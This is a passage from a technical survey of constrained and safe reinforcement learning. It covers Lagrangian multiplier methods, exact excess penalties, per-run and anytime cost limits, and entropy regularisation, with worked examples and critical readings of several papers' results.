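brings the expected cost to exactly d. Since both policies tie at λ*, the mixture is a best safe policy. In the example the probability is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1.

### More than one budget

With several budgets, there may be no weights that make every maximiser safe, even when some policy stays strictly within every budget. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) study an agent that monitors two regions. From its base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and its objective is to spend as much time as possible at the base. An optimal policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, which gives a third of the time in each place.

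The penalised version is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in the first region and λ₂ in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If the weights are equal and above 1, staying forever in either region is optimal. If both equal 1, all policies are equally good. In the remaining case, where one weight is 1 and the other is smaller, the agent neglects the region with the smaller weight.

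So for every pair of weights, some maximiser fails to meet a requirement, even though the agent could meet both with room to spare by spending 40% of its time in each region. This happens because time above the minimum in one region can offset a shortfall in the other. A penalty applied only to shortfalls would prevent this.

### Algorithms that adjust the multiplier

Since the optimal multiplier is usually unknown, many algorithms adjust λ as they go. After evaluating the current policy π, they update

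λ ← max{0, λ + β(J_C(π) − d)},

where β is a step size. The price of cost rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. Dual descent maximises the Lagrangian fully before each update of λ. Primal-dual algorithms only improve the policy a little each time, which requires much less computation.

In the two-action example, dual descent from λ = 0 starts with θ = 1. This exceeds the budget by 0.09, so with β = 1, λ rises by 0.09 in each round until it passes 1. The maximiser then becomes θ = 0, and λ falls by 0.01 in each round until it drops below 1 again. From then on, the algorithm uses θ = 1 in about one round out of ten. The average θ approaches 0.1, the best safe choice, although no round uses that value. A smaller β keeps λ closer to 1, but θ still jumps between 0 and 1.

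The average cost is within budget in the long run. Adding up the multiplier updates over K rounds shows that the average excess over the budget is at most λ_K/(βK), where λ_K is the final multiplier and β is the step size. With slack, the multiplier stays bounded, so this bound goes to zero as K grows.

Primal-dual algorithms can oscillate too. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* with a choice between two options, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, where the agent must choose the second at least 70% of the time. They ran the natural policy gradient primal-dual method, which *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) analyses, for 1,000 iterations, and its policy kept oscillating around the optimum. The oscillation doesn't contradict the method's guarantee, which applies to the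 average over iterations, as *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes in its survey of such results.

One practical response, borrowed from control engineering, is to set λ from the size of the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed this, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the two-action example, if θ and λ both change in small steps according to the basic rules, they circle the solution without settling on it. A term proportional to the current excess damps this motion. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and includes the earlier update rules as special cases. Its experiments, all in simulation, show less oscillation. Damping requires gradual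 policy updates, because an algorithm that exactly maximises the Lagrangian jumps between θ = 0 and θ = 1 however smoothly λ changes.

Another response is to deploy the average. The algorithm stores the policy from every iteration, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each run. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in the collection may greatly exceed the budget. The second objection matters more when the agent draws a policy less often. In the two-action example, drawing a new policy for every run leads to failure one time in ten, the same rate as with θ = 0.1. But if a manufacturer draws one policy and installs it in a whole fleet, there is a one in ten chance that every vehicle fails.

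An equivalent single policy exists, but finding it requires averaging the occupancy measures and dividing, as in the first section. Averaging the action probabilities in each state generally gives different returns. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't work either.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Recent work aims to make the last policy good enough to deploy, which researchers call last-iterate convergence. A common method adds a small bonus, with weight τ, for the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its actions are. The bonus breaks ties, so each λ has only one maximiser. In the two-action example with a single choice, this maximiser is

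θ = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1(λ − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 0.001, θ falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as λ passes 1, and it equals 0.1 at λ of about 1.022. A fixed weight can now select the best safe policy, but an error of 0.001 in λ near that point still changes θ by about 0.009. In general, a smaller bonus distorts the original problem less but makes the policy more sensitive to λ.

Lu and colleagues prove how many policy updates such methods need to bring the reward within about ε of the best and the violation to at most about ε. Their dual descent method needs on the order of 1/ε² updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a single policy update per multiplier update, this becomes 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε³·⁵ if the first policy is accurate for the initial multiplier. With K policy updates per multiplier update and the same accurate start, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 2.75 for K = 2. Halving ε multiplies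 the number of updates by about 11 when the exponent is 3.5, and by 4 when it is 2.

The new results improve on earlier ones mainly by assuming less. They need only slack and a finite process, and an extension covers larger problems with suitable features. Most earlier results of this kind required the process to have a positive probability of starting in every state. One method without this requirement, for processes of fixed length, needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates.

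The final policy can still exceed the budget slightly, so a designer who needs strict safety has to run the algorithm with a budget a little below d. Because V is concave, lowering the budget by h reduces the optimal reward by at most h(V(d) − J_R(π₀))/ξ, where π₀ is any policy with slack ξ ≥ h.

Lu and colleagues also tested the single-update version with an accurate start on two small grid problems, with 21 and 25 states, and it converged without oscillating. For each method, they searched over settings and reported the one with the best final reward among those that nearly met the constraint, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods perform without such tuning. Every state was equally likely at the start, so the experiments satisfy the assumption that the theory removes.

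### Keeping the multiplier during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the policy keep switching. They add λ to the state and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train one policy that maximises the Lagrangian for each value of λ. After training, the agent continues to update λ from the costs it incurs and acts on the current value.

In the monitoring problem, each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on the time it must spend in one region. When the deficit in a region grows large enough, the agent switches to a policy of staying there until it has caught up. None of the individual policies is optimal, but the agent spends an average of a third of its time in each region.

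The method applies to tasks that continue indefinitely, where returns are long-run averages instead of discounted sums. If there is slack and the agent's estimates of its returns are unbiased, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, not only in expectation. The average reward is within βB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far the amount at any step can differ from the requirement. A smaller step size β therefore brings the reward closer to the optimum but makes the agent slower to correct a deficit.

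An ordinary primal-dual algorithm could also keep running after deployment, since its behaviour satisfies the requirements on average. But it has to relearn the policy after each switch. In one run on the monitoring problem, the multiplier for the first region passed 1 about 8,000 rollouts before the policy changed. The deficit keeps growing during such delays, whereas a policy trained for all values of λ switches immediately.

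A larger experiment had four regions, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. The agent met every requirement in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no other reward, so the experiment tests only whether the method satisfies constraints, not how much reward it gives up to do so. The guarantee also depends on the agent making up for earlier deficits, which is impossible if a single failure destroys it.

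*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the multiplier with a running total of constraint violations and savings, which it adds to the state. At each step it adjusts the reward by the change in a function of this total. The function is quadratic near zero and linear further out, so each adjustment stays bounded. Over a run, the adjustments add up to the difference between the function's first and last values. The paper contrasts this with a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has used up its budget. That method is meant to make every run safe, but its unbounded penalty would rule out the regret analysis that the bounded version allows.

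## Penalties charged only above the budget

A plain penalty that makes every maximiser safe usually leaves part of the budget unused, because it also charges for cost that the budget allows. The excess penalty, with weight κ, applies only to the part of the cost return above the budget, which gives the objective

J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d).

A safe policy now scores exactly its reward return, however much of the budget it uses.

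### Why the penalty is exact

Suppose strong duality holds, some safe policy attains V(d), and κ is greater than λ* (the smallest optimal multiplier, if there are several). A safe policy scores at most V(d), and only the best safe policies reach it. An unsafe policy has J_C(π) − d > 0, so

J_R(π) − κ(J_C(π) − d) < J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ g(λ*) = V(d).

The first step uses κ > λ*, and the second follows from the definition of g. Therefore every unsafe policy scores less than V(d), so the maximisers are exactly the best safe policies.

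In the two-action example, the reward and cost returns both equal 0.1θ, the budget is 0.01 and λ* is 1. The objective rises with θ up to θ = 0.1, then has slope 0.1(1 − κ), which is negative for any κ above 1. For any such κ, the unique maximum is therefore at θ = 0.1, the best safe policy. No plain penalty could make that policy the unique optimum. At κ = 1, the proof fails because every θ from 0.1 to 1 scores 0.01.

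Every κ above λ* gives the same maximisers, so a loose upper bound on λ* is enough to choose κ. In the earlier example, where the slack gave a bound of 12, any κ above 12 works.

With several budgets, each gets its own excess penalty, and κ must be greater than the largest multiplier. In the monitoring problem, no pair of plain weights worked, but any κ above 1 works. Each unit of time in a region means one unit less at the base, while each unit of shortfall incurs a penalty of κ. The agent therefore spends exactly the required third of its time in each region.

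### Quadratic penalties

Squaring the excess gives a smoother objective, J_R − κ·max(0, J_C − d)², but the penalty is no longer exact. In the two-action example, a policy that exceeds the budget by x scores 0.01 + x − κx². This is highest at x = 1/(2κ) if κ is at least about 5.6; for smaller κ, θ = 1 is best. With κ = 100, the cost return is 0.015, which is 50% over the budget. With κ = 1,000 it is 0.0105, and no finite κ brings it down to 0.01.

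Under a squared penalty with coefficient κ, the best policy exceeds the budget whenever raising the budget slightly would increase the achievable reward at a positive rate λ, because the penalty has zero slope at the budget. The excess is roughly λ/(2κ).

### Why the excess penalty is not an ordinary reward

The return from an ordinary reward is linear in the occupancy measure, but the excess penalty has a kink at J_C = d. Whether one more minute of speeding adds to a van's penalty depends on how much the van speeds on average over all its rounds. The current state and action don't contain this information, so no fixed reward function of state and action can reproduce the objective.

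A learning algorithm can still follow the gradient of this objective, which is the gradient of J_R below the budget and of J_R − κJ_C above it. In effect, the algorithm trains on a plain penalised reward whose weight switches between 0 and κ, and it needs a fresh estimate of J_C at every update to choose between them. In the two-action example, suppose it estimates the cost of the best safe policy from 100 runs. On average, ten runs move to the failure state, but in about 42% of such batches more than ten do, and the algorithm then applies the full penalty to a policy that is exactly on budget.

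### Deep-learning versions

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applied the excess penalty to deep reinforcement learning. Its method, P3O, modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. At each update, P3O estimates the current policy's cost return, predicts how changing the policy would alter it, and penalises any predicted excess over the budget.

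The prediction uses the states that the current policy visits, but a changed policy would visit different ones. Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting worst-case error in the objective grows in proportion to κ. So a very large κ does harm in practice, even though it leaves the exact maximisers unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) object that the theory behind P3O gives no range for κ. P3O either raises κ gradually up to a maximum or rescales the estimated benefits and costs of actions so that one fixed κ suits different tasks.

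The main experiments used two simulated tasks with five random seeds each. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving around a wide circle but must stay within a narrower zone. In PointGather, a simple robot collects apples and avoids bombs. The baselines were three constrained methods: CPO, which solves an approximate constrained problem at each update; PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts λ during training; and FOCOPS.

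| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

P3O earned the highest reward on both tasks and finished close to the cost limits. This fits its objective, which gives no incentive to stay far below the budget. On AntCircle, PPO-Lagrangian used only about half of its budget. On another task, which had separate limits for hazards and pillars, versions of P3O that penalised only one kind of cost exceeded the limit on the other, while the full version met both limits.

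*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) builds on the same idea. The researchers worry that a policy reaching the budget early in training may get stuck at a poor local optimum there. Their method, C3PO, therefore penalises an update if it uses more than a fraction w of the remaining budget. With w = 0.05, as in their experiments, using half of the remaining budget takes about 14 updates at the full allowance. The policy approaches the limit gradually, roughly along the "central path" that a barrier method follows as its barrier weakens. If the current policy is over budget, or if w = 1, the penalty is the same as P3O's.

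Because the penalty is exact, C3PO can use it in place of the hard limit on each update without changing the solutions. Milosevic and colleagues prove this in their appendix for κ strictly above the multiplier. Their main text and the P3O theorem also allow κ to equal the multiplier, but the tie at κ = 1 in the two-action example shows that this isn't enough.

The experiments used eight simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and five seeds per method. The table gives the average results for C3PO and P3O at the end of training.

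| Task | C3PO reward | C3PO cost | P3O reward | P3O cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,122 | 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 3,020 | 27.0 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,492 | 4.2 |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 1,633 | 14.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | 0.2 | 40.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 14.1 |

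Milosevic and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier penalty methods of this type and keeps more strictly to the cost limit. P3O earned more reward on three of the four running tasks, and each method exceeded the limit on two tasks. C3PO had a large reward advantage on PointGoal, but its cost was about 50% over the limit. Its best results are on RacecarCircle and PointPush, where it earned far more reward than P3O and stayed within the limit.

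C3PO also missed reward that was available within the cost limit. On RacecarCircle it earned 25.9, while an earlier method by the same group earned 29.5 at a cost of 20.2, which is within the limit. A policy that maximised the excess-penalty objective would have earned more than 25.9, so training didn't find one.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, combine linear and quadratic penalties in a method called EPO. They argue that a linear penalty is too weak when a policy is far over budget. After rescaling the excess, EPO uses a linear penalty up to ½, a quadratic one above 1, and an equal mixture in between. Their general theorem requires the penalty weight to grow without limit, but they also show that the purely linear version is exact once its weight exceeds the multiplier.

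EPO's implementation loses this property because it replaces max(0, x) with the smooth function log(1 + eˣ), which already rises below the budget. The effect depends on the scale of the costs. In the two-action example, without EPO's rescaling and other adjustments, a weight of 1.9 on this smooth penalty gives θ = 1 and a weight of 2.1 gives θ = 0. The costs there span a much narrower range than the one over which the function bends, so the smooth penalty acts almost like a plain cost penalty.

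Gao and colleagues tested EPO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and only three seeds. They report that EPO met the limit faster than five competitors on navigation tasks where the initial policy was over budget. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on two of the running tasks, but its costs fluctuated widely.

### Where the proofs need convexity

The exactness proof uses convexity only for strong duality, which relies on averaging occupancy measures. Milosevic and colleagues assume a concave reward and a convex cost, and use this to show that the best safe solution also maximises the Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues work directly with neural-network parameters. They assume that the best safe parameters satisfy the usual first-order conditions and conclude that these parameters optimise the Lagrangian. That step is valid for convex problems, but returns are generally neither convex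 nor concave in a network's parameters.

Suppose a van drives two legs of a trip, and its network is too small to distinguish them, so it drives fast on each leg independently with the same probability w. The van gets a reward of 1 if it drives fast on both legs, and each fast leg costs ½. The reward return is then w² and the cost return is w. With a budget of ½, the best safe choice is w = ½, which gives a reward return of ¼.

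The first-order conditions hold at w = ½ with a multiplier of 1, but that point minimises the Lagrangian w² − (w − ½). With κ = 1.2, always driving fast scores 1 − 1.2 × ½ = 0.4, so the maximiser is unsafe even though κ is above the multiplier. The maximiser is w = ½ only when κ is above 1.5. Even then, always driving fast remains a local maximum until κ reaches 2, so gradient ascent that starts close to w = 1 can stay there.

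A network that can represent every policy avoids the first problem, because the best returns it can achieve are those of the full policy class. The penalized objective can still have unsafe local maxima, since exactness concerns only global maxima.

Without convexity, the excess penalty can also need a much larger weight than the plain penalty. Suppose the only available policies are a safe one with no reward or cost and an unsafe one with reward 1 and cost 0.501, and the budget is ½. A plain penalty makes the safe policy best if λ exceeds about 2. The unsafe policy exceeds the budget by only 0.001, so κ must exceed 1,000. The slack condition holds for the plain penalty in any class of policies because that penalty keeps shrinking as the cost falls further below the budget. The excess penalty is zero for every cost within the budget, so it needs mixtures of policies to make up for the difference.

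### Limits on each run

Even the best safe policy may exceed the budget on some runs. Suppose that on each round, a van is equally likely to meet light or heavy traffic and can speed for up to ten minutes. Each minute of speeding earns 1 in light traffic and 2 in heavy traffic, and the budget is five minutes (ignoring discounting).

Under expected-cost safety, the best policy speeds for ten minutes in heavy traffic and not at all in light traffic. Its average cost is exactly five and its average reward is 10. Its excess penalty is zero, although every round in heavy traffic exceeds the limit by five minutes. If every round must stay within the limit, the best policy speeds for five minutes in each, with the same average cost but an average reward of 7.5.

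The designer can enforce the limit on each run by penalising the expected excess per run, κ·E[max(0, C − d)], where C is the total cost of a run. Every run is safe when this expected excess is zero, so the earlier theory for a zero budget applies, and κ must exceed the largest ratio of extra reward to expected excess. In the example this ratio is 2. With κ = 1.5, the van still speeds for ten minutes in heavy traffic, because each minute of speeding beyond the five-minute limit adds 2 in reward and only 1.5 in penalty. With κ above 2, it stops speeding after five minutes in both kinds of traffic.

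This penalty becomes an ordinary reward if the state includes the cost accumulated so far. The agent loses κ for each unit of cost it incurs after reaching the limit, and standard algorithms can maximise the result. (If the rewards are discounted, the designer divides the penalty at step t by γᵗ to cancel the discount.)

When the budget limits each run, the agent also needs to know its accumulated cost to act well. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the budget is 1, and the second step offers a large reward at a cost of 1. An agent that knows its accumulated cost can take the reward half the time, while one that doesn't must always decline it to stay within budget. Remembering the past adds nothing when the constraint is on expected cost.

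### Reward penalties with accumulated cost

Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, use this enlarged state but charge a run that exceeds the budget λ times its whole cost, not just the excess. A run within the budget incurs no penalty. This makes it easier to deter runs that are only slightly over. If a run can earn 10 at a cost of 5 and the budget is 4.99, a penalty on the excess needs κ above 1,000 to deter it, while a penalty on the whole cost only needs λ above 2.

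They compare their penalty with the plain one in a small example with three paths and a budget of 4. Two paths earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The policy must take each path with probability at least 0.1. The plain penalty favours the third path once λ exceeds 2.5, while theirs does so once λ exceeds 1. Under either penalty, the best policy then takes the third path with probability 0.8. Its expected reward is 4 and its expected cost is 3.4 (the paper incorrectly gives 3.8).

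In the example, their penalty can work at a lower weight, but it gives the same policy, which is far from the best safe one. Taking the low-cost path half the time has an expected cost of exactly 4 and earns 5.5. An excess penalty on expected cost selects that policy when κ is above 2.5.

Jiang and colleagues claim that, unlike with other methods, raising λ always guarantees a policy that meets the expected-cost limit. Their theorem gives a sufficient weight,

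λ ≥ (R* − R₀)/φ,

where R* is the highest reward return of any policy and R₀ is the highest among policies that keep every run within budget. To find φ, take the contribution that runs within budget make to a policy's expected cost, find its largest value over all policies, and subtract it from the budget.

The proof compares the maximiser with the best policy that keeps every run within budget. That policy scores R₀ with no penalty, so the maximiser's expected penalty can't exceed R* − R₀. Runs over budget therefore contribute at most (R* − R₀)/λ ≤ φ to the maximiser's expected cost. By the definition of φ, the other runs contribute at most d − φ, so the total expected cost is at most d.

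The theorem thus needs some policy that keeps every run within budget. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, an earlier version with the proofs, state this assumption in passing. Without it, raising λ can make a safe maximiser unsafe. Take a budget of 5 and two policies:

- Policy A earns 10. Its runs cost 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its expected cost is 1.
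- Policy B earns nothing. Its runs cost 10 with probability 0.08 and otherwise 5, so its expected cost is 5.4.

Policy A scores 10 − λ and policy B scores −0.8λ. A maximises the score when λ is below 50, and its expected cost is well within the budget. Above 50, B maximises the score even though its expected cost exceeds the budget. B's penalty is smaller because fewer of its runs go over the limit, and the penalty doesn't include the cost of its other runs.

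The bound also fails if some policy costs exactly the budget on every run, because φ is then zero. This failure is less serious, since the gap condition still guarantees that some finite λ is large enough if the process is finite and some policy keeps every run within budget.

The first experiment of Jiang and colleagues doesn't satisfy the assumption about individual runs. An agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid to a goal worth 100, loses 1 per step, and incurs a random cost between 1 and 1.5 whenever it enters a pit. The budget is 2. The agent takes a random action with probability 0.05, so every policy has some chance of entering pits twice and exceeding the budget.

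Safe DQN and Safe SAC, which adapt two standard deep reinforcement learning methods, met the expected-cost limit after 1,000 episodes. A competing method based on Lyapunov functions got a higher reward, but its cost was more than twice the limit. On two robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, Safe SAC got the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. All results are averages over five runs.

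These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Safe SAC also uses an estimate of future cost to restrict its choice of actions. In a direct test of the penalty weight λ on the grid, values of 1, 5 and 10 all performed well, while 0.001 was close to having no penalty.

### The computational cost of anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every step of every run. With non-negative costs this is the same as every-run safety, because the total never decreases, so a run that ends within budget was never above it. If costs can be negative, the requirement is stricter. For example, a car that refuels at the end of a trip may finish with almost as much fuel as it started with, but it still can't run out halfway.

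One method solves the problem without a penalty. Starting from zero accumulated cost, it lists the combinations of state and accumulated cost that the agent can reach using only actions that are certain to keep the total within budget. It then solves an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are these combinations. A deterministic policy is always good enough, because if a policy randomises between actions that all respect the limit, the agent can pick the most rewarding one instead.

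The problem is hard because the total cost can take so many values. If an agent can incur or avoid costs of 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling at each step, there are 2ᴴ possible totals after H steps, or 32,768 after 15 steps. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because the knapsack problem is a special case of it. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard.

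This difficulty remains with penalties. If all costs are whole numbers, a run over budget exceeds it by at least 1, so any κ above the highest possible total reward is large enough. Maximising the penalised objective then solves the same knapsack problem. Problems with expected-cost constraints are much easier, since linear programming solves them efficiently in finite processes.

Many practical cases are manageable because the costs take few distinct values. With a single budget and costs stored to k bits of precision, there are at most H·2ᵏ⁺¹ possible totals over H steps. For finer costs, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H. The rounding errors add up to at most ε, so the policy earns at least as much as the optimum but may exceed the budget by up to ε. The method is efficient as long as single costs aren't very large relative to the budget and the size of the problem.

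If exceeding the budget d is unacceptable, the designer can run the same method with a budget of d − ε. The policy then stays within d, but its reward is guaranteed only relative to the best policy for the smaller budget. Even a slightly smaller budget can greatly reduce the best achievable reward. For example, an item of weight 5 fits within a budget of 5 but not 4.99, so lowering the budget loses the item's entire value.

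In tests on random knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while a version that allowed the agent to exceed the budget by 10% handled 100 steps in about two seconds. On problems of 10 to 50 steps, this version and the one that never exceeds the budget earned similar rewards, even in the worst of ten trials at each length, so the strict limit lost little reward here.

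## From the optimum to the policy that training finds

The conditions so far ensure that exact maximisers are safe, but training usually stops at a policy that scores somewhat below the maximum. How much of each guarantee still holds for that policy depends on whether there is slack.

### Stopping short of the maximum

Suppose training returns a policy π whose penalised score is within ε of the highest possible. Let π₀ be a policy with a cost return of at most d − ξ. Since π scores at most ε less than π₀,

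J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) ≥ J_R(π₀) − λ(d − ξ) − ε.

J_R(π) is at most R*, so rearranging gives

J_C(π) ≤ d − ξ + (R* − J_R(π₀) + ε)/λ.

The policy is therefore safe if λ is at least (R* − J_R(π₀) + ε)/ξ. In the earlier example, with R* = 10, J_R(π₀) = 4 and ξ = 0.5, each unit of ε adds 2 to the required λ. If the designer keeps λ = 12 and training stops 1 short of the maximum, the cost return can reach 1.083, slightly over the budget of 1.

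This calculation treats ε as fixed, but the objective contains λJ_C, so training errors that affect cost count for more as λ grows. If the shortfall is ε₀ + bλ, the condition becomes

λ ≥ (R* − J_R(π₀) + ε₀)/(ξ − b),

and it applies only when b is less than ξ. With ε₀ = 1 in the same example, λ must be at least 17.5 for b = 0.1 and 70 for b = 0.4. If b is 0.5 or more, the argument gives no sufficient weight at all.

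With a budget of zero there is no slack to absorb the error. If π₀ has zero cost, the same inequality gives

J_C(π) ≤ (R* − J_R(π₀) + ε)/λ,

which is small for a large λ but not zero. A better bound is available when the extra reward per unit of cost never exceeds some number L, the condition under which a finite penalty works. For λ > L, a policy within ε of the maximum has a cost return of at most ε/(λ − L). Suppose the best safe policy earns 4 and the only alternative earns 10 at a cost of 2, so that L = 3. With λ = 1,000 and ε = 1, the bound is 1/997. A mixture that follows the unsafe policy once in 1,994 runs has exactly that cost, so the bound can't be improved.

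If training can only return deterministic policies and their cost gap is δ, any λ above (R* − J_R(π₀) + ε)/δ ensures that the returned policy is completely safe. Otherwise, a policy with a small discounted cost can still be certain to crash in the distant future.

For the excess penalty, strong duality gives a similar result. A policy that exceeds the budget by x scores at least (κ − λ*)x below the maximum, so a policy within ε of the maximum exceeds the budget by at most ε/(κ − λ*). The maximiser often uses the whole budget, so even a small error can make the policy unsafe. As with multiplier methods, training with a slightly smaller budget corrects for this, and the bound then uses the multiplier for that smaller budget.

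### What a network can represent

The slack argument requires only one network of the chosen size that has slack, and that network doesn't have to reproduce a known safe policy exactly. If it imitates a policy with slack 0.5 and its cost return is 0.2 higher, it still has slack 0.3. With a zero budget, a similar imitation error makes the network unsafe, which leaves no safe policy to compare with.

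The failure-state argument also requires a policy class in which the action in one state can change without affecting actions in other states, because the proof works by replacing the action at a trajectory's last viable state with a safe one. Networks that share parameters across states may not meet this requirement.

Suppose a van earns 1 per step for driving fast and 0 for driving slowly. After 50 steps it reaches a bend, where driving fast also earns 1 but causes an immediate crash with penalty p. The trip ends after the bend, and γ = 0.9. If the policy can choose a separate speed for the bend, slowing down there is optimal for any p above 1. A network that can't distinguish the bend from the straight road has to use one speed throughout. Driving fast scores about 9.95 − 0.00515p and driving slowly scores 0, so p must exceed about 1,931 for driving slowly to be better. If the bend comes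 after 100 steps, the threshold is about 376,000. Letting the network choose between the speeds at random, with the same probabilities at every step, doesn't change either threshold.

The time from mistake to failure is the same in all these cases. The penalty must be larger for the restricted policy because avoiding the crash also means giving up the reward on the straight road, and because discounting now starts at the beginning of the trip.

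### When every action keeps some probability

Many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, with a weight α called the temperature. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value including future bonuses. Every action therefore has a positive probability, however low its value.

For a single choice between a safe action worth 0 and an unsafe one worth 1 − p, the unsafe action has probability

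1 / (1 + exp((p − 1)/α)).

Without the bonus, any penalty p above 1 eliminates the unsafe action. With the bonus, reducing the action's probability to 0.001 requires p to be about 7.9 when α = 1 and about 1.7 when α = 0.1. Each further tenfold reduction requires increasing p by only about 2.3α.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues extend this to finite processes with deterministic dynamics and bounded rewards. For any small probability η and any tolerance, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy assigns probability at most η to each action that leaves the viable set, in every viable state. Its probabilities for the remaining actions are within the tolerance of the optimal policy's in the constrained problem with the same entropy bonus.

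The proof compares values. The penalty lowers the value of leaving the viable set without limit, while a safe policy puts a fixed floor under the value of staying. For k actions and rewards between r_min and r_max, this argument gives the risk level η whenever

p > [ (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) + α( ln k/(1 − γ) + ln(1/η) ) ] / c_out.

Here c_out is the smallest discounted cost that can follow a step out of the viable set. The published constant is looser because it multiplies the entropy term ln k by k. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, four actions, η = 0.01 and an immediate failure of cost 1, the threshold is about 11.8 for α = 0.1 and 28.5 for α = 1. If the failure comes ten steps later, the thresholds rise to about 34 and 82. The proof gives no comparable formula for the penalty that brings the other probabilities within the tolerance.

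The risk η applies to each action at each step, so it can add up to a large risk over a run. An agent with a 0.001 chance of leaving the viable set at each step has a 63% chance of leaving it within 1,000 steps. The threshold depends on η through a logarithm, so making η 100 times smaller adds only 4.6α/c_out to the required penalty.

A designer can also deploy the *mode*, the deterministic policy that always takes the most likely action. The most likely of k actions has probability at least 1/k, so if η is less than 1/k, the mode never leaves the viable set, even though the original policy sometimes does.

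### Entropy and distance from failure

The entropy bonus has the useful side effect of favouring routes further from danger. In a gridworld with a cliff, an agent next to the edge has three safe moves and an agent elsewhere has four, so the highest possible entropy of a safe policy is ln 3 next to the cliff and ln 4 elsewhere. Massiani and colleagues computed the optimal policies and found that the mode moved away from the cliff as the temperature rose. But the penalty needed for a safe mode also rose, so any fixed penalty eventually became too small.

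They then trained agents on two simulated tasks with soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-regularised algorithm. Training was noise-free, but in the tests they added random disturbances to each policy's most probable actions. They did 25 training runs at each temperature and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes.

In the first task, a pendulum earns the most reward for leaning towards 40°, which it can't hold with the available torque. Falling to 90° is a failure, with a penalty of 90. Actions range from −2 to 2. With disturbances of up to 1, policies trained at a temperature of α = 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, while those trained at α = 0.3 almost always did. With disturbances of up to 1.6, the success rate was 53% at α = 0.3 and close to 100% at α = 0.9. At higher temperatures, the pendulum stayed more upright and earned less reward.

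The second task used a one-legged hopping robot. The paper's text gives the failure penalty as 500, but its list of settings gives 300. With disturbances of up to 0.5 on actions between −1 and 1, success rose from 31% at α = 0.1 to 92% at α = 0.8, though results varied widely between training runs. At high temperatures, some agents stood still. Even without disturbances, the success rate was only 93% at α = 0.1 and 89% at α = 1. The theorem covers the optimal policy in a finite process, but this task is continuous, and training on it didn't reliably produce a safe policy.

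### Why large weights can make training worse

A learning algorithm estimates from sampled runs how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost. The penalty weight λ multiplies any error in the cost estimate, so doubling λ doubles that error, and averaging it back down takes four times as many runs. In the ROSARL gridworld, large penalties produced safer policies but slowed convergence. Value estimates can also become unstable when neighbouring states share parameters but only some of those states lead to a large penalty.

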